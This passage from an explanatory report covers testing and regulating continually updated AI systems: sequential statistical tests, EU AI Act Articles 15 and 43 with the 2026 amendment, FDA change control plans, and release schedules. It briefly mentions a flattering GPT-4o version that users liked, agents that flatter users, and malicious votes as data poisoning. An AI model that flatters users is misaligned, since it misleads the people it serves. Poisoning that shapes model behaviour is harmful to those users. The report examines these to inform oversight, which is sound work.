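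A company with 1,750 versions a year could play a separate game for each, but it might then get up to 88 false alarms. Raising the target from $20 to $35,000 keeps the chance of any false alarms that year to 5%. Detecting a complaint rate of 20% then still takes only about 240 conversations, but detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes about 19,000, even with bets designed for a change of that size.

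The method helps rule out results that are due to chance, but it can't show whether the test measures the right thing. If OpenAI had applied it to thumbs-up ratings, the company would only have become more certain that people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the Act's testing requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as biometric identification and hiring, and safety components of certain products. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and its instructions must state its accuracy.

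Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a system that favors graduates of one university might strengthen that bias by learning from hiring decisions that managers made on its advice. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against data poisoning, which would plausibly include the malicious votes that Hillel and colleagues studied.

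The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. A change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body.

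The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change these rules on learning systems, but it postponed Article 15, which will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to products. It did not postpone the section that contains Article 43, so the Act's general date of August 2, 2026 seems to apply there. However, assessors will have little to check until the requirements take effect.

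Systems on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives companies a reason to avoid major design changes to old systems. The amendment doesn't specify whether learning new parameters from users counts as a change of design.

An agent that prepares sales reports isn't high-risk just because it acts or learns. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and Articles 15 and 43 apply to an agent built on such a model only if the agent is a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the kinds of system that an assessment body is competent to assess.

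Neither article mentions user memory. A saved note is an output that later becomes an input, so a biased note fits the description of a feedback loop. But the rule on feedback loops covers only systems that "continue to learn", and it is unclear from the articles whether saving notes counts as learning. The general duty to withstand errors that arise from interaction with people would apply to a high-risk system either way.

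### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize future changes to a medical device when it authorizes the device. A 2022 statute gave it express authority to do so, according to FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the manufacturer's plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

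For example, a plan for a hypothetical heart monitor might allow retraining on each hospital's data, as long as every new version still detects 95% of the dangerous rhythms in a fixed set of recordings.

The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically, or "continuous learning", and changes that involve a person, according to the National Law Review. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that manufacturers should say which kind they plan and whether a change will be the same everywhere or vary by clinic or patient. The label should warn users that the device's performance may change. Draft guidance also covers monitoring after release, because models may become less accurate over time, MedTech Dive reports.

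There is little experience of using these plans for systems that learn on their own. Healthcare Dive reports that, as of November 2024, the FDA had authorized change plans but no adaptive AI device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* finds that the agency doesn't appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, although it gave one such application a "breakthrough designation" in March 2026. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on these devices links risk to how strongly a tool directs users or how independently it acts, and to the consequences of a wrong output.

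The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover an office agent or its memory. But they allow for changes that differ between patients, which is the closest either set of rules comes to addressing adaptation to individual users.

Both the FDA's plans and the exemption in Article 43 require the developer to describe changes in advance. This works for retraining toward a known target, but nobody can list everything users will teach an agent. The developer could instead specify what the agent may save, which tests each version must pass and what triggers a rollback. It is unclear whether regulators would accept this, particularly the FDA, which wants planned changes to be specific.

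### Frequent updates or occasional releases

Supporters of continual updating can point out that frequent releases needn't mean more harm. If a developer collected the same changes into four releases a year, those releases would still contain 17.5 harmful changes, and tests that catch 90% of them would still miss 1.75. Small updates also make faults easier to trace, because engineers have five hours of changes to search instead of three months' worth. Users can then get a repair the same day.

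Speed also keeps the training data on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data raises the risk of reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps.

The argument for occasional releases is that they leave more time for testing. If three months of work raised the share of harmful changes caught from 90% to 99%, only 0.175 a year would get through. Some harms take more than five hours to appear, however many testers a company has. Outside evaluators also need a version that doesn't change while they test it. If their work took two weeks, Cursor could have replaced that version 67 times by the time they reported on it.

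No one seems to have directly compared the harm from the two schedules. Continual updating is probably as safe as the alternative for code suggestions that programmers check within minutes and can easily undo. The case for it is much weaker when the effects of advice take weeks to appear, or when an agent flatters users and they enjoy it.

A developer can also update memory and parameters on different schedules. The agent could save "fiscal quarters" as a note immediately, while changes to the shared parameters would go through slower tests first. But skills learned from users would then take longer to reach everyone, and the training data would be older.
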